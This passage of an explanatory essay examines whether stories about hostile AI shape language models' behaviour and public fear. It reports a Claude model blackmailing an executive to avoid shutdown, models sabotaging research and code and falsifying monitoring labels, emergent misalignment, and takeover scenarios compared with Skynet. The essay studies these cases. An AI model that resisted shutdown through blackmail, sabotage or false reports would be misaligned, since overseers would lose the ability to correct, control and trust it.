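The misalignment is also easy to reverse once noticed. Fewer than 200 examples of secure code removed almost all of it from one of Wang and colleagues' models, and good health advice worked nearly as well. Noticing it may be harder, because the toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still passed every test of its behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that in Anthropic's work on cheating, ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation but left it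 misaligned when it acted as an agent, so a developer who tested only the chatbot would have missed the problem.

### How a story could become an instruction

If models learn their characters from text, stories about hostile AI may teach them what kind of character an AI is. Suppose a model has to continue an email exchange in which an AI discovers that an executive plans to shut it down. The model's training text includes summaries of *2001* and *The Terminator*, their many imitators, and a good deal of worried writing by AI researchers. The AI accepts being shut down in very few of these texts. A model that has learned what usually comes next will predict that the AI resists, and if it controls an email account, it can act on that prediction. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, because people's fear of disobedient machines would have helped to produce them.

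Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four versions of a model that is far smaller than the leading systems, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The first version learned from ordinary web text. For the second, a filter removed about 9% of the documents, which took out most writing about AI, including references to evil machines such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus about 1% of artificial documents, written by other language models as news reports, research papers, science fiction and film summaries. The AIs in these documents faced high-stakes decisions, and they chose badly in one version's set and well in the other's.

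The researchers then gave each version thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

| What the model learned from | Scenarios based on articles | Scenarios based on textbooks |
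|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The textbook scenarios are the better test, because the artificial documents described situations like those in the article scenarios. On the textbook scenarios, extra stories of badly behaved AIs made no difference. The rise from 45% to 51% on the article scenarios looks less alarming given that a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. Extra stories of good behaviour had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations the stories hadn't covered.

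The strongest evidence that existing writing about AI contributes to harm is the drop from 40% to 22% when the filter removed it. But the filter removed news and research as well as fiction, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to films. Surprisingly, after all four versions had gone through the same later training, the one that had learned from the most bad examples behaved better than the one that had learned from ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training. In other experiments, where they added the bad examples in a different way, some of the harm remained after later training.

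The benefit of good examples lasted through later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary web text. Leading companies put their models through much longer and more varied later training, which might erase the difference. Multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence of what an agent will do over several hours with access to real tools. And good examples did not protect the models from emergent misalignment, so a model that acquires a good character early can still develop a bad one.

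Vetter and colleagues' results suggest another limit on what stories can do. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many descriptions of villains from fan websites, along with accounts of domination and angry political blogs. Models trained on this human writing did not become reliably malicious. At most 4.6% of a model's answers were misaligned, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. When models were trained instead on questions and answers that a language model wrote based on the same documents, up to 10.4% of answers were misaligned and most of the rest made sense. The model with the 10.4% result gave 4.0% misaligned answers when the questions and answers were based on random documents.

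A villain's biography may therefore give a model the material for a bad character without teaching it that the Assistant is that character. Examples in which an assistant answers a user link the two much more directly. This explanation fits the rest of the evidence, but Vetter and colleagues used a thousand documents at the end of training, so their experiment can't rule out a stronger effect from the millions of documents used at the beginning.

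### Did stories make Claude a blackmailer?

Anthropic has blamed stories for the blackmail that its researchers provoked in 2025. In a statement on X, quoted by Euronews (2026), it traced the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical account, is more cautious.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude resorted to blackmail mainly because of a gap in its safety training, rather than because something in its training had accidentally rewarded blackmail. Nearly all of its safety training at the time consisted of conversations, so it had hardly any examples of how to behave with an email account and other tools. The researchers think Claude therefore treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what its original training text had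 taught it to expect from an AI. They say those expectations most likely came from science fiction.

In a related test, in which the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI another name than when it was called Claude, although the possible gain from sabotage was the same. An agent that was only calculating how best to reach its goal should have ignored the name, so the result favours the explanation that the model was playing a character. The model still misbehaved fairly often when it was called Claude, which suggests that the better-behaved Claude character only partly determined its behaviour.

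The researchers also tried to change the character with new stories. They had a model write fiction in which AIs acted in line with Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's long statement of how it wants Claude to behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but training on them reduced misconduct in the tests. Training an experimental model on a larger set of documents about the constitution, combined with such stories, cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Some of the most useful stories showed an AI with good mental health setting boundaries, taking criticism calmly and getting through difficult conversations.

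Kutasov and colleagues found a more effective and efficient remedy than stories in a small set of conversations where a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice. These conversations reduced the average rate of misconduct across three tests from 22% to about 1%. Examples of an AI refusing to misbehave, in situations very close to the tests, reduced it only to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Explaining the reasons for good behavior seems to have helped Claude more than changing the stories did.

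The success of good stories doesn't prove that bad ones caused the blackmail, since a remedy can work without removing the original cause. A direct test would require training Claude again from the beginning without the stories about evil AI, and Anthropic doesn't report having done that. Tice and colleagues did something similar, but with a much smaller model and a filter that also removed most other writing about AI. Ordinary means-end reasoning could also have produced the blackmail. In one typical response, the model began with the goal of serving American interests, observed that a shutdown would prevent this, and chose blackmail as the most effective way to stop the shutdown. The argument for indifferent AI describes the same kind of reasoning, which doesn't depend on a model having learned from fiction.

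Futurism's *Blame Game* mocked Anthropic for shifting the responsibility onto humanity. That is a fair criticism of the statement on X, but less fair to the technical account, in which the company faults its own safety training. Both explanations can be true, since stories may have supplied the behaviour Claude fell back on, and Anthropic had failed to teach it anything better for that situation.

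Euronews also reports the company's claim that its later models "never" blackmail anyone in the test. The test scenario has been public since June 2025, so newer models may have been trained on descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using models whose original training ended before the scenario was published. They say that a perfect score on the current tests does not guarantee safety. In July 2026 Anthropic announced new case studies on its *Alignment Science Blog* in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI.

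### Should developers remove the warnings?

If frightening stories make models worse, developers might want to leave them out of the training data. But a simple filter would also remove much of the research on how AI systems deceive people and resist control, because it can't easily separate a warning from an example. A model that had never come across these ideas would be poor at helping researchers prevent such behaviour, and might fail to recognise when it was in a dangerous situation.

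Tice and colleagues' results suggest that this sacrifice is unnecessary. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did better than the one trained on filtered data, although its training data also included all the usual warnings. Many of the added documents described an AI that considers a harmful action, sees why it is tempting and decides against it. A model trained on such a document learns the warning and the right response together. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell slightly, by two to four percentage points. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last 1% of the model's original training, so a developer could improve an existing model without starting again.

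Good examples may be harder to provide for the AIs that worry people most. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks the problem could become far worse once models regard themselves as superhuman. A model that thinks of itself as a helpful chatbot can draw on many transcripts of helpful chatbots, but one that thinks of itself as a superintelligence has no real examples, and the best-known fictional ones are Colossus and Skynet. Nobody can fully test Hubinger's prediction before such a system exists, but it suggests that the most useful new stories would be about very powerful AIs that behave well, stories that screenwriters have little reason to write.

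### Does a played villain want harm?

The Next Web (2026) offered a less alarming reading of Anthropic's explanation, suggesting that Claude recognised a familiar plot and completed it. That would be far less mysterious than a machine having its own goals. On this view, a model playing a villain no more wants to hurt people than a novelist writing a murder does.

The novelist comparison, like the earlier one with an actor, assumes that someone with separate wishes creates the character. A novelist's own wishes keep her from committing the murders she writes about, but a language model may have no such separate wishes. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the persona selection model as the claim that later training teaches a model to attribute all its text to a single character, the Assistant. If the Assistant turns malicious, there may be no kinder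 author to overrule it. Nobody has established whether language models contain such an author, so the comparison can't settle whether an AI could come to want harm.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "want". If wanting requires feelings, we don't know whether any AI wants anything. For safety, a definition based on behaviour is more useful. An AI wants harm if it chooses harmful actions in many different situations, looks for another way when something blocks it, and continues when the harm no longer serves any other goal. A character played consistently by an AI model could meet this definition as well as a person could.

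No system described so far meets the standard. ChaosGPT had the aim but was too incompetent to pursue it. The models that blackmailed an executive usually didn't do so when nothing threatened them or their goal. Emergently misaligned models come closest, because their harmful advice serves no further purpose. But they give it in only a minority of answers, and Costa and Vicente found that they contradict themselves even within a role.

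Some of these models describe themselves as bad. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) asked models to rate themselves on scales such as good or evil and helpful or unhelpful. Unaltered models gave themselves misalignment scores averaging 0.04, while a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned through training on trivia gave itself between 0.56 and 0.89. The ratings tended to match how harmful the models were, so they could help developers detect misalignment. They don't show that a model secretly wants to do harm, because we would expect a model playing a villain to describe itself as one.

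A sick man who stops taking his medicine on a chatbot's advice is in the same danger whether the model hates him or is only playing a part. The difference matters to developers because the cause determines the remedy. If a model misbehaves because it has slipped into a bad character, better examples, or even the right name, can bring back a good one. But a character that changes so easily can change again when a user writes a clever prompt or a company fine-tunes the model on carelessly chosen data. If a model misbehaves because harm is the quickest way to finish its task, a pleasant character may not be enough to stop it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sometimes expressed ethical doubts and usually carried on anyway. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that good stories would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

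It is also hard to tell from a model's internal activity which kind of problem it has. Researchers have built detectors that look there for signs of deception, but Gupta and colleagues warn that these can react to villainous characters and dramatic situations even when the model is being honest. A company that relied on such a detector might get a false alarm whenever a customer asked for help with a villain's dialogue.

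## Do films shape what the public fears about AI?

Language models learn about hostile machines from text, while people learn about them largely from films. It is tempting to conclude that films are the reason people fear AI, and journalists often treat this as settled. According to Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, for instance, entertainment "strongly shapes" how people perceive AI. That conclusion combines three claims, which need different evidence:

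- People know the images. A pollster can establish this by asking them.
- People who know the images better are more afraid. To test this, researchers have to measure exposure to fiction and fear of AI in the same people.
- The images cause the fear. The best test is an experiment in which chance decides who sees them, and the next best is a study that follows the same people over time.

People know the images of hostile AI from films. The evidence is contradictory on whether science fiction fans are more afraid of AI than other people. There is little evidence that films cause much of the public's fear, but nobody has found a way to test the effect of a lifetime of watching them.

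### Who knows the Terminator?

In 2019 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked people aged 16 and over which machines with artificial intelligence they knew from films, books or comics. According to Futures Garden's *AI and science fiction*, 76% knew the Terminator. The German Informatics Society, which commissioned the poll, named the Terminator and R2-D2, the helpful robot from *Star Wars*, as the country's best-known AIs.

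Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, found a similar mixture in the United States. In spring 2020 their team at the University of Texas at Austin gave 1,222 people a list of images of AI from entertainment and asked which ones came to mind. The most common choice was helpful robots (53%), followed by killer robots (43%).

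In Britain, Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 people for "Scary Robots" (2019). They presented eight statements, one for each hope or fear that Cave and Dihal had identified in fiction. The statement for "uprising" was that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. Of the respondents, 44% had heard this idea before, 45% were concerned about it and 30% thought it likely to come true. But when the researchers asked people to describe AI to a friend, only 14 of the 622 who answered mentioned fiction. A quarter mentioned robots, which may owe something to films, though people also know of real robots in factories and homes.

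Seeing hostile AI in films doesn't necessarily make people afraid of it. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a study of focus groups on AI in medicine, quotes a participant who had probably first come across AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and came away with the impression of "a fantasy world". Someone who thinks of AI as fantasy may worry about it too little.

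### Are science fiction viewers more afraid?

In the Texas survey, people who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. The belief was slightly more common among people who considered the portrayal of AI in entertainment realistic (24%) than among those who didn't (19%). Nader and colleagues report this link as statistically significant, but a gap of this size between groups of 455 and 175 people would appear by chance about one time in five even if realism made no difference. Their test probably also included people with no opinion on realism.

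Among those who took a side, 83% of the people who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic about the future of AI, compared with 64% of those who found them unrealistic. The people who found the portrayals realistic were also less likely to think that AI could replace human jobs. This study is the basis for Scientific American's claim that entertainment strongly shapes perceptions, but its results support only a much weaker claim.

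Another American survey, announced in the University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020), found that avid science fiction viewers were more in favour of developing AI than other people were. Among people who don't watch science fiction, 55% favoured it. Avid viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found the opposite for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. In their survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, which they described on the politics website Good Authority, people who had seen a lot of science fiction films were more likely to oppose the weapons. The two findings are compatible, since someone can welcome AI in hospitals and still oppose autonomous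 weapons.

Opposition to autonomous weapons doesn't seem to come from ignorance either. It was highest among the highly educated, the well-informed and the military, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, and soldiers have better sources of information about weapons than films. People who know little about the subject also lean against it. In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode et al. (2024) surveyed the public in several countries, including France, India and Japan, and found that respondents were uncertain about military AI but tended to view it negatively and support regulation.

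The British results show that an idea can worry people who have never heard it. Only 20% of Cave and colleagues' respondents had heard that people might come to prefer AI's company to one another's, but 51% were concerned about it. More than twice as many had heard that computers might become more powerful than us, but fewer were concerned about that.

In *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (2024), Duan, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh reviewed nine studies and concluded that negative portrayals significantly increase fear of AI. But they searched specifically for research on negative stereotypes, so they could easily have missed studies in which fiction reassured people or had no effect. Their idea of a negative stereotype is also broad enough to include Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, because he lacks emotion. In *Media Use, Interpersonal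 Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues instead count him among the helpful and even heroic machines.

Even if people who watch films about AI were reliably more worried about it, we wouldn't know whether the watching or the worry came first, because people choose what they watch. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 people already worry about AI and films never change anyone's mind. If 60% of the worried people watch films about AI but only 30% of the others do, the audience consists of 180 worried people and 210 others, so 46% of viewers are worried. Among the 610 people who don't watch, only 120 are worried, or 20%. A survey would find that viewers were more than twice as likely to be worried, even though the films had no effect on them.

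The same problem can hide a real effect. If most fans start out enthusiastic about technology, films could make them all slightly more afraid of AI and still leave them more favourable to it than everyone else. The Delaware result therefore can't rule out that films frighten people. Personality complicates matters further. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, cite research that linked fear of AI to neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low moods, among both Chinese and German participants. Anxious people may also have different tastes in films from others.

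### How a film could change someone's judgement

There are good psychological reasons to expect films to affect what people fear about AI. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. After news of a plane crash, flying seems more dangerous, although the risk has barely changed. No AI takeover has happened, so the example that comes to mind is likely to be a fictional one, such as Skynet in the Terminator films. If people judge AI risk this way, they probably overestimate the chance of a sudden war with robots.

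Films may also shape fear of AI more slowly, through repeated exposure. The American communication researcher George Gerbner argued that people who watch a lot of television come to expect the real world to resemble it. He called this cultivation, and his best-known example was that heavy viewers overestimated their chances of becoming victims of violence. On this theory, a single film about rebellious machines has little effect, but hundreds of hours of such stories might lead viewers to expect real machines to rebel. Later researchers found that viewers who become absorbed in a story are more likely to adopt beliefs that fit it.

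Fiction also gives people plots for understanding the news. Communication researchers use the term "frame" for a storyline that gives meaning to events. In the "Pandora's box" frame, a technology escapes control and causes a catastrophe, while in the "social progress" frame it solves problems and improves lives. Someone who knows HAL already has a storyline for a report about a chatbot that resisted being switched off. Journalists have often made the connection for their readers. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, told Scientific American that when the institute began talking about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it".

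But the news doesn't always use the frightening plot. Brewer and colleagues examined coverage of AI from March to October 2020 and found the progress frame in 55% of it and the Pandora's box frame in 33%. Audiences also think about what they watch. *Popular culture and genetics* describes a study in which students used magazines, fiction and textbooks to make sense of human genetics, treated all three critically, and found "facts in fictions and fictions in facts".

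### Testing whether the images cause the fear

Young and Carpenter built an experiment into their survey. They asked everyone which hit films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so the films were fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

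Neither the reminder nor the name made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had also found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons was the same whether or not she used its real name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. When people explained their opposition in their own words, most gave moral or tactical objections, and few mentioned science fiction.

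The exception was the most devoted science fiction viewers. They were already more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder made them even more opposed. Because the order of the questions didn't depend on anyone's tastes, this increase can't be due to worried people choosing certain films. Young and Carpenter call the effect among fans strong. But the sample included few such fans, and a result from a small subgroup is more likely to be a fluke than one from all 1,000 people.

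The lack of a significant effect on everyone else is also not conclusive, because the experiment could have missed a small one. With about 500 people in each group, and roughly half of them opposed to the weapons, a difference would have to exceed about six percentage points to count as significant. More fundamentally, the researchers tested only the effect of a reminder. Most adults had known about killer robots for years, so comparing people who had just thought about the Terminator with people who hadn't doesn't show what either group would think if nobody had ever made the film.

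A 2021 experiment by James Bingaman and colleagues, summarised by Brewer and colleagues, did find that images affected support for AI. Participants received a message about AI in either the progress frame or the Pandora's box frame, along with pictures of either menacing machines, such as Skynet and the Marvel villain Ultron, or friendly helper robots. Support for AI was lowest among people who got the Pandora's box message with the menacing machines, and highest among those who got the progress message with the friendly robots. Pictures may therefore strengthen a message when they match its tone. Experiments like this measure immediate reactions, which may fade within a week.

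Brewer and colleagues tracked support for AI over time in a nationally representative panel of Americans. The amount of technology news people followed predicted changes in their support, but the amount of science fiction they watched did so only in combination with other habits, such as following the news and talking about technology. Perhaps the same film alarms a viewer who has just discussed a dangerous system with friends but only entertains one who has been reading about medical advances. Measuring change makes it less likely that existing attitudes explain the result, but people who watch science fiction may still differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure.

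These studies make it plausible that fiction reinforces a fear when something else has already prompted it. None of them shows that fiction gave the general public a fear it would not otherwise have had.

### Easy to imagine, harder to believe

Fiction may affect what people can imagine more than what they expect. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of whom were studying science or technology. They asked the students to describe a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what they thought would really happen.

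The students found the bad future easy to describe. About a third used a well-known title as shorthand, including one who answered, "Like the Matrix!" Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Their descriptions of a good future were mostly brief and vague. Robots would do the cooking and cleaning, healthcare would improve, and society would otherwise stay much as it is. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap".

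Yet most of the students didn't expect the vivid futures they had described. They typically thought that films contain some truth but greatly exaggerate it. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six dismissed it entirely. Many placed the worst scenarios 100 or 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because they thought the films were unfairly negative.

The students could picture a war with robots far more easily than a better society, but they considered modest improvements more likely. This does not fit well with the theory that people judge likelihood by how easily examples come to mind. However, the students may have been more careful than usual because an interviewer was asking, and urban university students may be unusually good at separating fiction from forecasts. The interviews also don't prove that films made the war easier to picture than the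 better society, since people might find a good future harder to describe even without science fiction.

### Does concern follow films or events?

Stat Significant found that the share of AI characters in films who are villains has hardly changed in seventy years. That share therefore can't explain a sudden change in public opinion, such as the one in 2023. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It jumped to 52% by August 2023 and was still 50% in 2025.

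In those eight months of 2023, millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time, and prominent AI scientists warned publicly that the technology could lead to human extinction. The killer-doll film *M3GAN* was also in cinemas that winter, but films about dangerous machines come out nearly every year, whereas ChatGPT was new. The timing favours real events over films as the explanation, though it can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings. Brauner and colleagues cite a study of newspaper headlines that found more coverage of AI, and more negative coverage, after ChatGPT's launch.

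The Budapest interviews also suggest that experience with AI can partly replace fiction as a source of people's ideas about it. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed half of their students in 2021 and 2022 and the other half in 2024 and 2025, when many had used ChatGPT or similar programs. The later group relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some felt that using AI had shown them that the films exaggerated, while others thought the films were more believable because AI already spoke so fluently.

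British surveys from 2026 show serious concern about AI, but much of it is about jobs, a fear that has little to do with Skynet. In ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, Bobby Duffy, who directs the Policy Institute at King's College London, stressed the public's worry about jobs, especially for young people starting their careers. Two thirds of the public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, and one in five thought AI would lead to civil unrest. Simperl's conference presentation *More fear than hope* (2026) reports majority support for slowing AI down to protect jobs. She adds that the public pays far less attention to AI than specialists do, and that the messages that reach the public are mostly about risks.

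Fear of losing control of AI is harder to track because pollsters have measured it with such different questions. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports a British Science Association finding from that year that 36% of the public saw AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival. In Cave and colleagues' survey, 30% thought it likely that computers would become more powerful than us. An older poll of 2,000 British adults, described in IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator*, produced the headline that 62% believed killer robots would become reality. The pollsters had first reminded people that films and television portray robots that malfunction and kill humans, then asked how far away that technology was. The wording of these questions varies too much for the three figures to show a trend. Answers to the same question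 from before and after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would be much better evidence of how people react to a real incident.

### Where the public and the experts differ

If films distort the public's expectations, the public should differ from experts most on the things that happen in films. Brauner and colleagues' survey allows a rough test. They asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI about 71 things that AI might do or become within ten years. Each person rated 15 of these, chosen at random, on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen", which the researchers converted to scores from −100 to +100. A score of −20 corresponds to the third point, just on the unlikely side of the middle, and is not a probability.

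| In ten years, AI … | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 |
| considers humans as a threat | −12 | −47 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | −24 |
| decides about our death | −33 | −38 |
| conducts international diplomacy | −26 | −31 |
| destroys many jobs | +46 | +57 |
| supervises our private life | +56 | +61 |

The public was far more likely than the experts to expect the first three outcomes in the table, which could all come from the plot of a *Terminator* film. The two groups were fairly close on the other four, and the experts were slightly more likely to expect surveillance and job losses, so the public wasn't more pessimistic about everything.

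Part of the gap may exist because the public's average answers stayed closer to the middle of the scale, which would make the public look more alarmed about anything the experts considered almost impossible. This could account for much of the difference over the destruction of humanity. It doesn't explain the difference over loss of control, because the experts considered AI diplomacy even less likely than loss of control, and the public nearly agreed with them about diplomacy.

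Something therefore seems to raise the public's expectation of losing control in particular. Films are an obvious possible cause, but news reports and scientists' warnings could also contribute. The public was also much more likely than the experts to expect AI to make people lonely, with a gap of 47 points. That has little to do with killer robots, although *Her* and *WALL-E* deal with something like it. Brauner and colleagues mention negative portrayals as one possible reason why risk counted for nearly twice as much in the public's overall judgement of AI as in the experts'. They don't report what people had watched, so they can't test this explanation.

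The experts' answers aren't reliable either. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and e-mails to authors, and only about 25 experts rated each statement. People who work in AI may also be biased in its favor. In larger surveys, AI researchers' estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe vary widely.

Respondents also rated how positive or negative each development would be if it came true. The experts gave the destruction of humanity −81, the worst score of any outcome in the table. The public gave it −43, milder than the −51 it gave to AI supervising people's private lives. People were probably recording a quick impression, and surveillance felt more real to them than the end of humanity, since hardly anyone can believe that surveillance is worse than extinction.

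## Do film comparisons help or mislead the debate on AI risk?

Many people who warn about AI reject comparisons to the Terminator. In a 2018 conversation with the writer Sam Harris, Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about the subject, and Harris called the idea of spontaneously malicious machines a "cartoon fear". The journalist Kelsey Piper said in a 2021 podcast that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk. She argued that people picture robots that hate humanity and conclude that the whole subject is ridiculous.

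Skluug, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected these remarks to disagree with them. According to skluug, the films and the serious case for AI risk share two premises, that people may build an AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. This overlap doesn't make the rest of the story a good guide, so the films' other features need checking one at a time.

### The Terminator, feature by feature

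| Feature | In the *Terminator* films | In researchers' scenarios | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat | The AI harms people as a means to a goal or as a side effect | Fairly close |
| Consciousness | Skynet becomes "self-aware" | The AI doesn't need to be conscious | Poor |
| Sudden awakening | Skynet wakes up 25 days after it goes online | The AI's abilities grow, perhaps quickly, perhaps over years | Partial |
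| Control of weapons | The military puts Skynet in charge of strategic defence | People hand over control, or the AI takes it | Close |
| Resistance to shutdown | Skynet fights back when its operators try to pull the plug | An AI with almost any goal has some reason to resist | Close |
| Robot bodies | Humanoid machines do the killing | Software works through networks, money and people | Poor |
| A long war that humans can win | The war lasts for decades and the resistance wins | The AI wins quickly, or there is no open war | Poor |

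Critics of the comparison are least fair when they discuss malice. Piper and Harris object to the idea of machines that hate people, but the first two *Terminator* films explain Skynet's attack as self-defence. Skluug suggests that the critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, where Agent Smith does express disgust. Self-defence could also explain why Skynet is still hunting survivors decades later, since they include an organised army that is trying to destroy it.

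Consciousness is a real difference between the films and AI risk. An AI has to know that people can switch it off before it can plan to prevent this, but it doesn't have to feel anything. Someone who took the films literally would watch for a machine to wake up, and might pay too little attention to an ordinary program that was steadily getting better at hacking.

Films and AI risk scenarios are more alike in their treatment of weapons than some journalists have suggested. Dylan Matthews's Vox article "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier" drew on two scenarios by Paul Christiano. In one, AI systems seek influence until people can no longer take it back. Matthews took this to mean influence over people's opinions. Christiano replied that he had meant influence broadly, with control of the military as a central example, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

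*The Terminator* is no guide to Christiano's other scenario, because nobody fights in it. Companies and governments let AI systems pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as profits or the number of reported crimes, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society towards anything else.

The most falsely reassuring part of Terminator is its long war between humans and Skynet. Skluug concedes that Skynet never does anything especially clever and that the two sides fight on roughly equal terms. Skluug writes that if the real opponent were a superintelligence, the right description would be "worse than Terminator".

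### Is it wise to mention the film?

Skluug suspects that many people reject the comparison with *The Terminator* because they are afraid of sounding crazy, and gives two reasons why this is a mistake. First, if the risk does resemble the film, people should be honest about it even when it embarrasses them. Second, the denial may not work. An audience told that the risk is nothing like the film, and then that machines might kill everyone, will wonder whether it has misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something.

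skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroids as an example of fiction helping a cause. A comet struck Jupiter in 1994, the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* followed in 1998, and efforts to find dangerous asteroids won lasting support from both American parties. This is weak evidence for the power of films, because the real comet impact had already been in the news. Ord was not optimistic that campaigners on other risks could repeat the success.

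Research on messaging gives skluug's strategy little support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action on AI. They blame people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty in imagining exponential growth, and the lack of anything in their own lives to compare with extinction. In tests on 1,063 people, they found that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern more than warnings of extinction did. Referring to a film is different from warning about extinction, and a film might even supply the missing comparison. But the asteroid story is not enough evidence that mentioning Skynet would rouse the public.

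A film comparison is useful when the speaker names the feature that matches. "Skynet fought back because people tried to switch it off" is a short and fairly accurate introduction to the argument that an indifferent AI might resist shutdown. The looser comparison "AI risk is like *The Terminator*" also suggests robots, a machine awakening and a war. It suggests the wrong remedies too, because the heroes of *Terminator 2* blow up a laboratory, while the developers of real systems need better ways to train, test and supervise them.

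By 2026 people had less need to use Skynet as an illustration. They could cite the attack on Hugging Face as an example of AI agents joining forces against outsiders, and Yudkowsky and Soares had already invented a fictional AI called Sable. Anthropic brought fictional villains back into the debate as a possible cause of bad behaviour when it blamed stories about evil AI for Claude's blackmail.

### Two opposite errors

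Some people treat stories as evidence. Yudkowsky calls this "generalization from fictional evidence", a term he explained in a 2007 essay. The AI Alignment Forum entry *Generalization from fictional evidence* traces the term to a talk he gave in 2003. Hardly anyone believes *The Terminator* is a prophecy, but some people use it as a precedent. They respond to a proposal for a very capable AI by asking whether that didn't lead to a nuclear war, even though a screenwriter invented the war.

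A story also has to specify details that nobody could know. A forecaster can give a 30% chance that an AI will resist shutdown and admit to having no idea what would happen next, but a film has to show a particular machine that becomes self-aware on a particular date and loses to a particular hero. Each detail makes the scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly that way. The same is true of the Sable story, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on their arguments instead.

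Other people reject claims about AI risk because they resemble stories. In *AI Robopocalypse*, a column for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Carafano (2020) mentions Colossus and Skynet and then concludes that people are "no more likely to be menaced by machines than by vampires". But a threat's appearance in films does not show that it is imaginary, since films also feature real dangers such as epidemics and asteroids.

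Films about killer robots give little reason to raise or lower an estimate of the risk from AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will turn out to be very dangerous. Such films should raise that estimate only if studios are more likely to make them in a world where AI is dangerous than in one where it is safe. Studios make them because they sell tickets, so suppose the chance is 95% in both worlds. The estimate then stays at 10%. If the chance were 95% in the dangerous world and 90% in the safe one, the estimate would rise to only 10.5%. Likewise, a risk's resemblance to a film could lower the estimate only if such films were less likely in a world where AI is dangerous, and nobody has given a reason to think so.

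The novels of H. G. Wells illustrate both errors. In *The First Men in the Moon* (1901) he imagined a material that blocks gravity, and in *The World Set Free* (1914) he imagined atomic bombs. A reader who trusted Wells would have been wrong about the first, and one who dismissed whatever sounded like his fiction would have been wrong about the second. People needed physics to tell which of the two could be built.

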